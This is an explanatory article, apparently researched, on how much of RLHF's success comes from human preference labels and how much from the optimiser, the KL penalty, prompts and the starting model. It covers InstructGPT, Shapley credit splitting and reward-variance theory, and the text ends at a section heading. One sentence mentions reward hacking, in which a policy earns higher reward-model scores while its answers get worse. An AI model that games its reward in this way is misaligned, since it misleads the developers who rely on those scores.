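# How much of the success of reinforcement learning from human feedback is due to human supervision

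## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works and where people enter it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's comparisons of its answers. People read two or more answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model to give answers that the second model rates highly. Researchers first tried the idea on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017. RLHF became famous in late 2022, when OpenAI said it had used the method to train ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 among the later models that use it.

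The usual evidence for RLHF is a comparison between the trained model and the model it started from. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by further training its earlier model GPT-3. When paid labellers compared the largest versions of the two, they preferred InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time. Human feedback, which gives the method its name, was one of several things OpenAI added to GPT-3. The others were thousands of example answers, tens of thousands of customers' prompts, a learned scoring model, and a reinforcement learning algorithm with its own settings. Largely the same labellers who gave the feedback also graded the result. Any of these could account for part of the 85%, and it is hard to say how much without knowing what each one does.

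### One prompt through the pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses a running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to various language models. A person asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The person prefers the Ramaphosa answer.

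A freshly pretrained model would struggle to give either answer cleanly, because it has only learned to continue text. In an example from Lambert, the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an online gambling deadline and the rules for protecting new plant varieties. Developers address this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. One copy of the SFT model becomes the policy, the language model that the rest of the process will train, while another stays frozen as the reference model, which preserves the policy's starting point.

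Developers next collect comparisons between the SFT model's answers. The model picks tokens partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same prompt. Developers sample several answers and ask a labeller which are better. The prompts, answers and choices make up the preference data, and whoever made the choices is the label source. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine answers at once, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

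The reward model turns these choices into numbers. It is usually a language model whose output layer developers have replaced with one that produces a single score, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$:

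$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 2 and the Zuma answer 1. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that people will choose Ramaphosa 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, since only the difference counts. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of

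$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all the pairs, where $y_w$ is now the answer the labeller actually chose. In the example the loss is 0.31. Had the labeller picked Zuma it would have been 1.31, and training would have shifted the scores harder in the other direction. The formula assumes that everyone chooses by the same underlying scale, which, as Liu and colleagues point out, real labellers do not.

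Once the reward model is trained, the policy can train without anyone reading its answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's labellers ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model. The reinforcement learning stage then ran for 256,000 episodes, each consisting of one prompt, one answer and one score, with no human labels. During this stage, the policy learns about people's preferences only through the reward model's predictions.

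Those guesses are only trustworthy for answers that resemble the ones labellers compared. So developers maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's answers, and $\beta$ sets the strength of this KL penalty. If an answer has 100 tokens, each 10% more probable under the policy than under the reference model, its log ratio is about 9.5. At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, it loses 0.19 points of reward.

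The choice of $\beta$ matters a lot. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained several policies against one reward model with different penalties, then asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. Every run used the same human labels, so the labels alone can't explain the differences in summary quality.

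Finally, an evaluator judges the finished policy by comparing its answer to each prompt with another model's and picking one. The policy's win rate is the share of prompts on which its answer is picked. The evaluator may be a person or another model, and need not be the source of the labels used in training.

### PPO, DPO and GRPO

The objective above can be maximised in different ways. The optimiser is the algorithm and settings used to maximise it, and three algorithms come up often.

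Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which was used to train InstructGPT, is an online method, meaning that the policy writes new answers throughout training. The reward model scores these answers, and PPO raises the probability of those that score higher than expected and lowers the probability of those that score lower. The expected reward is predicted by another network, the value function. PPO also limits how much any single update can gain by changing the policy, hence "proximal". It needs a lot of computing resources because developers have to run a reference model, a reward model and a value function as well as the policy.

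Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, drops the value function. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's score with the group's average. If four answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 1, so training makes the top answer more likely and the bottom one less likely. The scores can come from a reward model or from a rule, such as a program that checks the answer to a maths problem.

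Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model and usually no fresh answers either. It trains the policy offline, on a fixed set of preference pairs. Liu and colleagues set out why this is possible. The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry formula only needs the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ term cancels. What remains is a loss in the policy's own probabilities:

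$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

In the running example, training would make the Ramaphosa answer more probable relative to the Zuma answer than it was under the reference model. DPO is much simpler than PPO, but it still has settings to tune. The DPO paper came out in May 2023, but by Lambert's account no model trained with the method had a clear impact until that autumn. The breakthrough models all depended on someone finding a lower learning rate (the size of each training step), which is not derived from human preferences.

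### Where people act

It is tempting to picture the human part of RLHF as a person choosing between two answers. In InstructGPT, people did a good deal more than that:

- They wrote prompts. Labellers made up the earliest ones, because few people were sending instructions to GPT-3. Most later prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models, and those customers came off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees.
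- They wrote demonstrations, the example answers for SFT. There were about 13,000 training prompts at this stage.
- They chose and instructed the labellers. Researchers screened candidates partly by how well they agreed with the researchers' own rankings, wrote the labelling instructions, and settled edge cases in a shared chat room.
- They labelled. About 40 contractors did the ranking, usually with one person per comparison. When two labellers did see the same comparison, they agreed about 73% of the time.
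- They chose settings, including $\beta$, the learning rates and the size of the reward model. After noticing that PPO made the model worse at some reading comprehension tests, the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text back into the training.
- They judged the results. Here the instructions changed. Labellers had put helpfulness first when producing training data, and the researchers now told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

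Here, "human labels" means only the choices recorded in the preference data, and "human input" means everything on the list. The distinction matters because an experiment can easily replace the labels and leave the rest unchanged. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model picks the preferred answers, but training may still use people's prompts, start from a policy that imitates people's demonstrations, and follow criteria that researchers wrote. A good result would show that the labels were replaceable, but it would be little evidence about the other human input. Most of the later evidence comes from experiments of this kind.

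The labels that Stiennon and colleagues collected reflect the researchers' view of quality as well as the labellers'. They say they defined a good summary by their own judgement, and hired labellers because they could not do all the comparisons themselves. They trained the labellers to agree with them, monitored the agreement, and fired the weakest performers.

### Where the credit comes from

The case for crediting people relies heavily on two OpenAI papers. In the summarisation work, Stiennon and colleagues started with models fine-tuned on Reddit posts and the summaries that Reddit users had written for them. They then collected about 65,000 human comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and optimised the summarisation models against it with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Labellers preferred the summaries of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers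 in a model) to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times its size, the figure was 43%. However, the RLHF models benefited from thousands of hours of paid, closely managed labour, while the supervised models imitated whatever Reddit users had written. A fair comparison would have spent the same labour on high-quality demonstrations, which the team said it could not afford. Differences in summary length also explained about a third of the gap between RLHF and supervised learning at 6.7 billion parameters.

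The same team also tried ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, as an alternative signal. They sampled many summaries and kept the one that scored highest, either under ROUGE or under the learned reward model. Labellers preferred the reward model's picks. But on pairs of summaries from the RLHF policy, ROUGE matched labellers' preferences about half the time, which is no better than chance. The result shows that a reward learned from comparisons is better than counting shared words, but leaves open whether people had to supply the comparisons. The reward model's accuracy also depended on more than the number of labels, since doubling the data raised it by about 1.1%, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%.

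InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to the tasks OpenAI's customers requested. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT and GPT-3 "differ only by the fact that InstructGPT is fine-tuned on our human data". Labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but this doesn't measure the effect of the rankings alone, because the human data also includes demonstrations and customers' prompts. Giving GPT-3 a few well-chosen examples in its prompt cut the figure to 71%. The closest measure of what the rankings and PPO added is InstructGPT's win rate of about 73% against the SFT model of the same size.

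The step from SFT to PPO changed several things at once. The PPO run used about twelve times as much computation as the SFT run. Labellers had written almost nine in ten of the SFT training prompts, whereas the PPO prompts all came from customers, as did the test prompts. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on prompts like those in the test, though the headline comparisons don't test this. The researchers also brought in new labellers who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labellers. InstructGPT also beat versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on two large public collections of language tasks, but those versions had different training data and no reinforcement learning. None of these comparisons changed only who supplied the labels while keeping the prompts, the reward model's design and PPO the same.

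## What it means to credit a gain to human labels

How much of InstructGPT's 73% win rate over the SFT model came from the human rankings depends on what OpenAI would have done without them. It could have stopped at the SFT model and collected no comparisons. It could have kept the same prompts, answers and training procedure but picked each winner by coin toss, removing only the labellers' choices. Or it could have asked a language model to pick the winners.

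How much of a gain to credit to human labels depends heavily on what they are compared with. If a language model's labels would also have produced 73%, then human labels added nothing over AI labels, though they may have added a lot over random ones. So a claim like "human feedback accounts for half the gain" means little without a stated alternative. The credit also depends on what the rest of the pipeline was doing.

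### Splitting a gain between labels and optimiser

Here is an invented example. A lab trains four policies from one SFT model, using either human or shuffled labels and either a weak or a strong optimiser. An evaluator then compares each policy with the SFT model, giving these win rates:

| | Weak optimiser | Strong optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 50% | 53% |
| Human labels | 54% | 65% |

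Human labels add 4 points under the weak optimiser and 12 under the strong one. The strong optimiser adds 3 points with shuffled labels and 11 with human labels. The 3 points may arise because the strong optimiser makes answers longer and the evaluator scores long answers higher. If the two improvements added up, the policy with both would score 50 + 4 + 3 = 57. It scores 65, and the other 8 points are the interaction, the part of the gain that appears only when both components change.

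The share of the 15-point gain credited to the labels depends on whether they are improved before or after the optimiser. Improving the optimiser first gives the labels 12 points, or 80%, while improving the labels first gives them 4 points, or 27%. Both calculations correctly describe the same four policies, so someone who wants to credit the labels can choose the first order and a sceptic can choose the second.

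The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff between players, averages over the possible orders. Labels get (4 + 12)/2 = 8 points and the optimiser gets (3 + 11)/2 = 7. For any set of components $N$, the general formula, as given in *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models* (2024), is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

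where $v(S)$ is the result when only the components in $S$ have been improved. With two components, this amounts to splitting the interaction down the middle. That is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the four win rates shows that an equal split is the true one. The formula is also expensive to apply. A lab that wanted to divide credit between labels, prompts, reward model, optimiser and starting model would need results for all 32 combinations.

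Even a carefully computed share applies only to the pipelines being compared. Suppose the lab replaces the shuffled labels with AI labels, and the policies trained on them score 52% with the weak optimiser and 64% with the strong one. Human labels now add 2 points with the weak optimiser and 1 with the strong one, for a Shapley value of 1.5 out of a total gain of 13. Their share drops from 53% to 12%, although the two policies trained on human labels have not changed.

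Shares of credit also vary with the setting in real data. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) used Shapley values to divide improvements in image classification between better algorithms, more computing power and more data. Algorithms got 71% of the credit for the progress from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, but only 25% for the progress from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L. In language modelling, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of estimated efficiency gains (on a logarithmic scale) to two innovations whose benefit depends on how much computing power the developer has, so a small lab that adopted them would gain much less. There is no reason to expect shares of credit measured in one RLHF setting to apply any better to another.

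### Identical labels, different policies

The KL-penalised objective shows where an interaction between labels and optimiser can come from. Its exact solution $\pi^*$, the one DPO is built on, makes each answer's probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective for a single prompt and rearrange:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

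The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so no other policy does as well. Dividing one answer's probability by another's removes $Z(x)$ and leaves a simple rule for the odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)} \cdot e^{(r(x,a) - r(x,b))/\beta}$$

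Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model gives the better one a probability of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, and the reward model scores it 1 point higher than the other. Setting $\beta = 1$ multiplies those odds by $e$, about 2.7, which raises the better answer's probability to about 0.23. Setting $\beta = 0.2$ multiplies them by $e^5$, about 148, which raises the probability to about 0.94. The labels, the reward model and the reference model are the same in both cases.

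With shuffled labels, an ideal reward model would score the two answers equally, and the probability would stay at 0.1 whatever the value of $\beta$, so lowering $\beta$ alone would not raise it. Human labels add 0.13 to the probability at the higher setting of $\beta$ and 0.84 at the lower one. Lowering $\beta$ would still get 42% of the credit for the total gain under the Shapley value, because the labels add much more when $\beta$ is low.

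More decisive labels can have the same effect as a lower penalty. If 90% of people chose the better answer, rather than the 73% implied by a 1-point gap, the gap would be about 2.2, and the better answer would reach a probability of 0.5 at $\beta = 1$. Keeping the original gap and setting $\beta$ to 0.46 also gives 0.5. Someone who saw only the finished policy couldn't tell whether the labels or the penalty had changed.

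The result also depends on the starting model. If the reference model gave the better answer a probability of 0.001, the optimum at $\beta = 0.2$ would give it only 0.13. A low penalty amplifies mistakes just as strongly. If the labels led the reward model to score the worse answer 1 point higher, the better answer's probability would fall from 0.1 to below 0.001.

All of this describes where training would end up if it ran to completion, but real training often stops earlier. At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, a 1-point gap would multiply the odds by $e^{50}$, or about 5 followed by 21 zeros. Long before that, developers run out of budget or the reward model's scores stop being trustworthy, so how quickly the policy moves also matters.

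### Why a perfect ranking can train slowly

Researchers usually grade a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it puts in the right order. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that the distances can matter enormously. Their key quantity is reward variance, which measures how much the scores vary over the answers the policy itself tends to write:

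$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

In the two-answer example, the variance of the score is $p(1-p)\Delta^2$, where $p$ is the better answer's probability and $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores. With $p = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 1$, the variance is 0.09. It can be low because the scores are close together. If $p$ stays at 0.1 and the gap shrinks to 0.01, the variance falls to 0.000009. It can also be low because the policy almost never writes one of the answers. With $p = 0.001$, the variance is about 0.001 even when $\Delta = 1$.

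The theorem assumes that rewards lie between −1 and 1, and that the policy writes one token at a time, using the standard softmax function to turn its raw outputs into probabilities. It also assumes that training follows the exact gradient of the KL-penalised objective in infinitely small steps. Real training takes finite steps and estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers. Under these assumptions, the time $t_\gamma$ needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by an amount $\gamma$ satisfies

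$$t_\gamma \;\geq\; \frac{C}{\big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\big)^{1/3}}$$

where the average is over the training prompts, and $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how sensitive the policy's outputs are to its parameters. If $C$ stays the same, cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to any measure of reward, including the true quality that the reward model is supposed to approximate.

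The argument goes as follows:

1. Training raises an answer's probability according to how far its reward exceeds the policy's average. If all the likely answers score about the same, there is almost nothing to push on. Unlikely answers can have unusual scores, but their influence shrinks with their probability. The gradient is therefore small.
2. A small gradient could still grow quickly once training began. Razin and colleagues ruled this out by showing that the higher derivatives are small as well.
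3. The policy's parameters therefore barely move, and neither do its answers. No measure of their quality can rise quickly.
4. Accuracy puts no lower limit on variance. Dividing every score by 1,000 preserves the whole ranking and cuts the variance by a factor of a million.

A reward model can therefore rank every pair correctly and still make training arbitrarily slow. Razin and colleagues also showed that a reward model can rank almost every pair incorrectly and still train a policy quickly. Their example uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer. The reward model gives one good answer a high score and puts all the others close together in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers, it ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly, but the policy still improves quickly if it already produces the good answer reasonably often.

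Accuracy still matters, because an inaccurate reward model is more prone to reward hacking, in which the policy earns higher scores while its answers get worse. How much it matters also depends on how developers use the reward model. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes several answers and the reward model picks one, with no further training. Only the ranking of the answers affects the result, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. The same human labels could therefore help a lot in best-of-N sampling and hardly at all in a short reinforcement learning run.

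### Does this happen in practice?

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They simulated human preferences with ArmoRM, an existing reward model, so "true reward" here means ArmoRM's score. They relabelled UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with ArmoRM's choices and used about 33,000 examples to train five reward models, which differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy's own answers. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half the prompts, which did not change how it ranked the answers to any prompt.

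| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half the pairs from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| No pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, flattened on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers trained the policy against each reward model with RLOO, an online method that compares each answer's reward with the average for the other answers to the same prompt. The flattened ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, one imperfect reward model even raised the true reward more than ArmoRM itself did, although ArmoRM defined the true reward. This advantage was temporary, because with longer training the true reward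 under an imperfect reward model levelled off sooner and could fall.

After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers, and 0.94 with an average of the two. These correlations should be read with some caution because they come from only six reward models. The researchers built one of the six to be accurate and slow, which partly explains the poor result for accuracy. With the smaller Pythia-1B, the correlation for variance fell to 0.41. It fell to 0.26 when the researchers first fine-tuned that model on UltraFeedback, which left the trained reward models with similar variances.

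A second set of experiments used four publicly available reward models, none of them deliberately made slow. The best choice depended on the starting policy. RM-Tulu-V2-8B produced the largest true gain for a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B (0.320, against 0.280 for the runner-up). For Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same model, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B produced the largest gain (0.124) and RM-Tulu-V2-8B the smallest (0.097). RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy in this comparison but was the least accurate on the policies' own answers. Training Pythia-1B with it raised the reward model's score by 0.474 but the true reward by only 0.108, the smallest true gain of the four.

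Changing the optimiser also changed the ranking. When Razin and colleagues replaced RLOO with GRPO for the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, RM-Tulu-V2-8B fell from a clear first to last, though the four reward models were close enough under GRPO that the differences could be noise. A ranking of reward models, or of the labels behind them, can therefore depend on both the starting policy and the optimiser.

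### How much does normalisation fix?

Dividing all of a reward model's scores by one number can spread them out, but it can't repair a reward model that gives answers similar scores on some prompts and not others. Razin and colleagues built their slow reward model with this flaw. They normalised each reward model by having the starting policy write 5,000 answers, then subtracting the mean of the model's scores on those answers and dividing by their standard deviation. This stops a reward model from looking better just because it uses bigger numbers. A different single divisor, tested on Pythia-1B, lowered the correlation between variance and true gain from 0.41 to 0.28.

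Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores for each prompt, so if all the scores for a prompt are multiplied by 0.001, the factor cancels. With GRPO, the flattened ArmoRM should therefore train a policy almost as quickly as the original. Razin and colleagues didn't try this combination, since their GRPO runs used only the public reward models. Their slow but perfect reward model is good evidence for the theorem, but its slowness is easy to fix.

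Real reward models are harder to repair because their scores contain errors, which grow when the scores are scaled up. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. On a prompt where the true quality of answers has a standard deviation of 1, noise makes up about 1% of the variance in the scores. On a prompt where that standard deviation is only 0.1, noise makes up half. GRPO scales the scores for both prompts to the same spread, so the unreliable scores get as much weight as the reliable ones. Similarly, *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a lower bound on the error in GRPO's gradient estimate that, all else equal, is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

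In the *Jointly Reinforcing* study, removing the division by the standard deviation improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when it was trained with a learned reward model. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by a language model, rose from 48.7% to 52.6%. On maths problems, where a program marked each answer right or wrong, the division made little difference.

Other maths results are mixed. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that dividing by each prompt's standard deviation helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but found no clear difference between the normalisation schemes at 7 billion. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, found that removing the division helped when nearly all the rewards were the same, as on easy problems, and made little difference when they were spread out.

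Normalisation also can't help when the policy doesn't sample the good answer. If that answer has a probability of 0.001 and GRPO samples four answers per prompt, it will appear in about 0.4% of groups. In the two-answer example, every other group would contain four copies of the worse answer with identical scores, so no choice of divisor would produce a preference.

Developers can normalise scores to fix low variance that comes only from their scale. Normalising doesn't help when the reward model can't tell the policy's answers apart, or when those answers are all alike. In those cases, developers need better reward models, more varied answers or more samples.

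### Some labels matter much more than others

A similar limit applies to DPO. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) proved that the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of the variance in predicted preference across pairs of the policy's answers. The prompt "Are you an AI assistant?" tends to get near-identical answers, so labeling them changes the policy little. Answers to "How to hack a computer?" can range from a refusal to full instructions, and a label there can change the policy a lot.

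Guo and colleagues then trained on only the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest estimated variance, and got better results than with the full dataset. They describe the labels as human annotations, although UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4. The result still shows that the number of labels is a poor guide to their contribution, because adding the other 90% of prompts and their labels made the results worse, even if every label was correct.

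A wrong score can even help. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) considered a prompt with one excellent answer worth 1, one mediocre answer worth 0.8, and many bad answers worth −1. If the policy starts out much more likely to write the mediocre answer, training on the true rewards makes that answer dominate, and progress stalls. Wrongly scoring the mediocre answer at −1 prevents this, and the policy moves straight to the excellent one. They proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily large when the excellent answer is rare enough at the start. The proof covers a single prompt and assumes that learning about one answer reveals nothing about the others.

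Their experiments were closer to ordinary RLHF. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. They tested how well ordinary accuracy, and several versions of it adjusted to ignore harmless errors, predicted the true gain. The adjusted versions usually predicted it better, but no correlation reached 0.4, and some were negative. Agreement with the preferred labels therefore only weakly predicted how much the policy would improve.

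### What theory can't settle

In the two-answer example, the first small training step changes the log-odds of the better answer in proportion to

$$\eta \; p(1-p) \; \Delta$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The labels influence $\Delta$ through the reward model, the starting model determines $p$, and developers choose $\eta$. The effects multiply, so if any factor is close to zero, improving the others achieves almost nothing. This is why it makes no sense to ask for the contribution of human labels in general.

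But the formula doesn't show which factor matters most in practice, because that depends on how much each one varies between real pipelines. If competent developers all have about equally good optimisers, differences in labels could explain most of the differences between their models. If AI labels produce nearly the same $\Delta$ as human ones, switching between them will change little, even if having some kind of label matters a lot. Finding out which is true requires measuring, for example, how much results differ between optimisers trained on the same preference data, or between label sources used with the same optimiser.

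## Experiments that change the optimiser and keep the preference data

Training the same starting model on the same preference data with different optimisers can show how much the optimiser matters. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with TÜLU 2 13B, an open SFT model built on Meta's Llama 2. They trained it with DPO and with PPO on five preference datasets, then averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks for factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. For PPO, they trained a new reward model on each dataset and used that dataset's prompts for training. Before preference training, the model averaged 56.8.

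| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

Chatbot Arena records votes by volunteers who compare chatbots, the StackExchange dataset uses votes from the question-and-answer site, and HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of human comparisons. Nectar and UltraFeedback are synthetic.

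PPO scored higher than the other optimiser on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. Moving from the worst dataset to the best added 6.3 points with either optimiser, and the datasets ranked in the same order. The dataset accounts for 96% of the variation in the ten scores, the optimiser for 3%, and the interaction between them for 1%.

Those percentages are no more general than the Shapley shares discussed earlier. If only StackExchange and HH-RLHF were included, the dataset's share would be about 80%. Comparing five datasets with two optimisers also tends to increase the dataset's share, because results usually span a wider range across five options than across two.

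The two methods differed more on individual skills than on average. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. It also scored 2.3 points higher on safety, almost entirely because of Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic answers. Training on their votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO, but only to 79.4 with PPO. On each of the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point.

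*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a theoretical survey from 2026, cites Ivison and colleagues for a gain of 8% from better data and 2.5% from using PPO instead of DPO. These figures come from different comparisons. The 8% is roughly how far the best models improved on the SFT model in instruction following and truthfulness, while the 2.5% is PPO's largest advantage over DPO in maths. The averages in the table are a fairer comparison and make the optimiser look even less important.

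### The same labels can carry different information

Ivison and colleagues gave DPO and PPO the same labels, but the two methods learned from different answers. DPO used only the stored answers, while PPO used a reward model trained on the labels to score new answers that nobody had compared.

PPO can also learn from prompts that have no labelled answers. Ivison and colleagues trained a policy on prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. With a large reward model, the policy's accuracy on the test problems rose from 46% to 62%, compared with 58% when they used UltraFeedback's prompts. A broader mixture of maths and coding prompts did not improve the overall average.

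Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated the effect of fresh answers more carefully by using the same loss for online and offline training, so that only the source of the answers differed. The loss was IPO (identity preference optimisation), a relative of DPO. Both depend on the quantity in square brackets in the DPO loss, which measures how far training has shifted the policy towards the preferred answer. DPO's loss keeps falling as this quantity grows, whereas IPO minimises its squared distance from a fixed target.

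The researchers started from four datasets of human comparisons. They needed preference judgements on demand, so they trained an 11-billion-parameter model on each dataset and treated its preferences as the truth. They used each model to relabel its dataset's training pairs and later to evaluate the finished policies. They trained the offline policy directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, they trained a smaller preference model on those pairs and used it to label the policy's own answers.

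At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, the online policies generally had higher win rates. Their best results also beat the best offline results on all four datasets, even though the researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training. The gap was largest on summarisation and helpfulness.

The online policy might have done better only because it saw a wider range of answers. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every labelled pair from an online run and trained an offline policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, but when the order was random, most of the online advantage disappeared on every dataset except Chatbot Arena. Both orders used the same prompts, answers and labels, so the labels cannot explain the difference.

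The order matters because the policy changes during training. In the original order, each pair contains answers that the policy is likely to write at that point. After shuffling, the policy may train on answers it no longer writes or would not yet write. A small amount of shuffling did little harm.

Training on higher-quality answers did not close the gap either. An offline policy trained on pairs written by the finished online policy barely improved on the SFT model. Pairs that included at least one answer from the SFT model worked better. The offline policies were also better at telling which answer in a stored pair the label favoured, with an accuracy of 60% to 70%, against less than 50% for the online policies, but they wrote worse answers.

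The effect of data order depends on the loss. Tang and colleagues also tried a simpler method in which the policy imitates the preferred answer in each pair, and with that method the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. Most of their policies had only 770 million parameters. Larger policies narrowed the gap between online and ordinary offline training, but a gap remained at 11 billion parameters.

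### Tuning and the starting model

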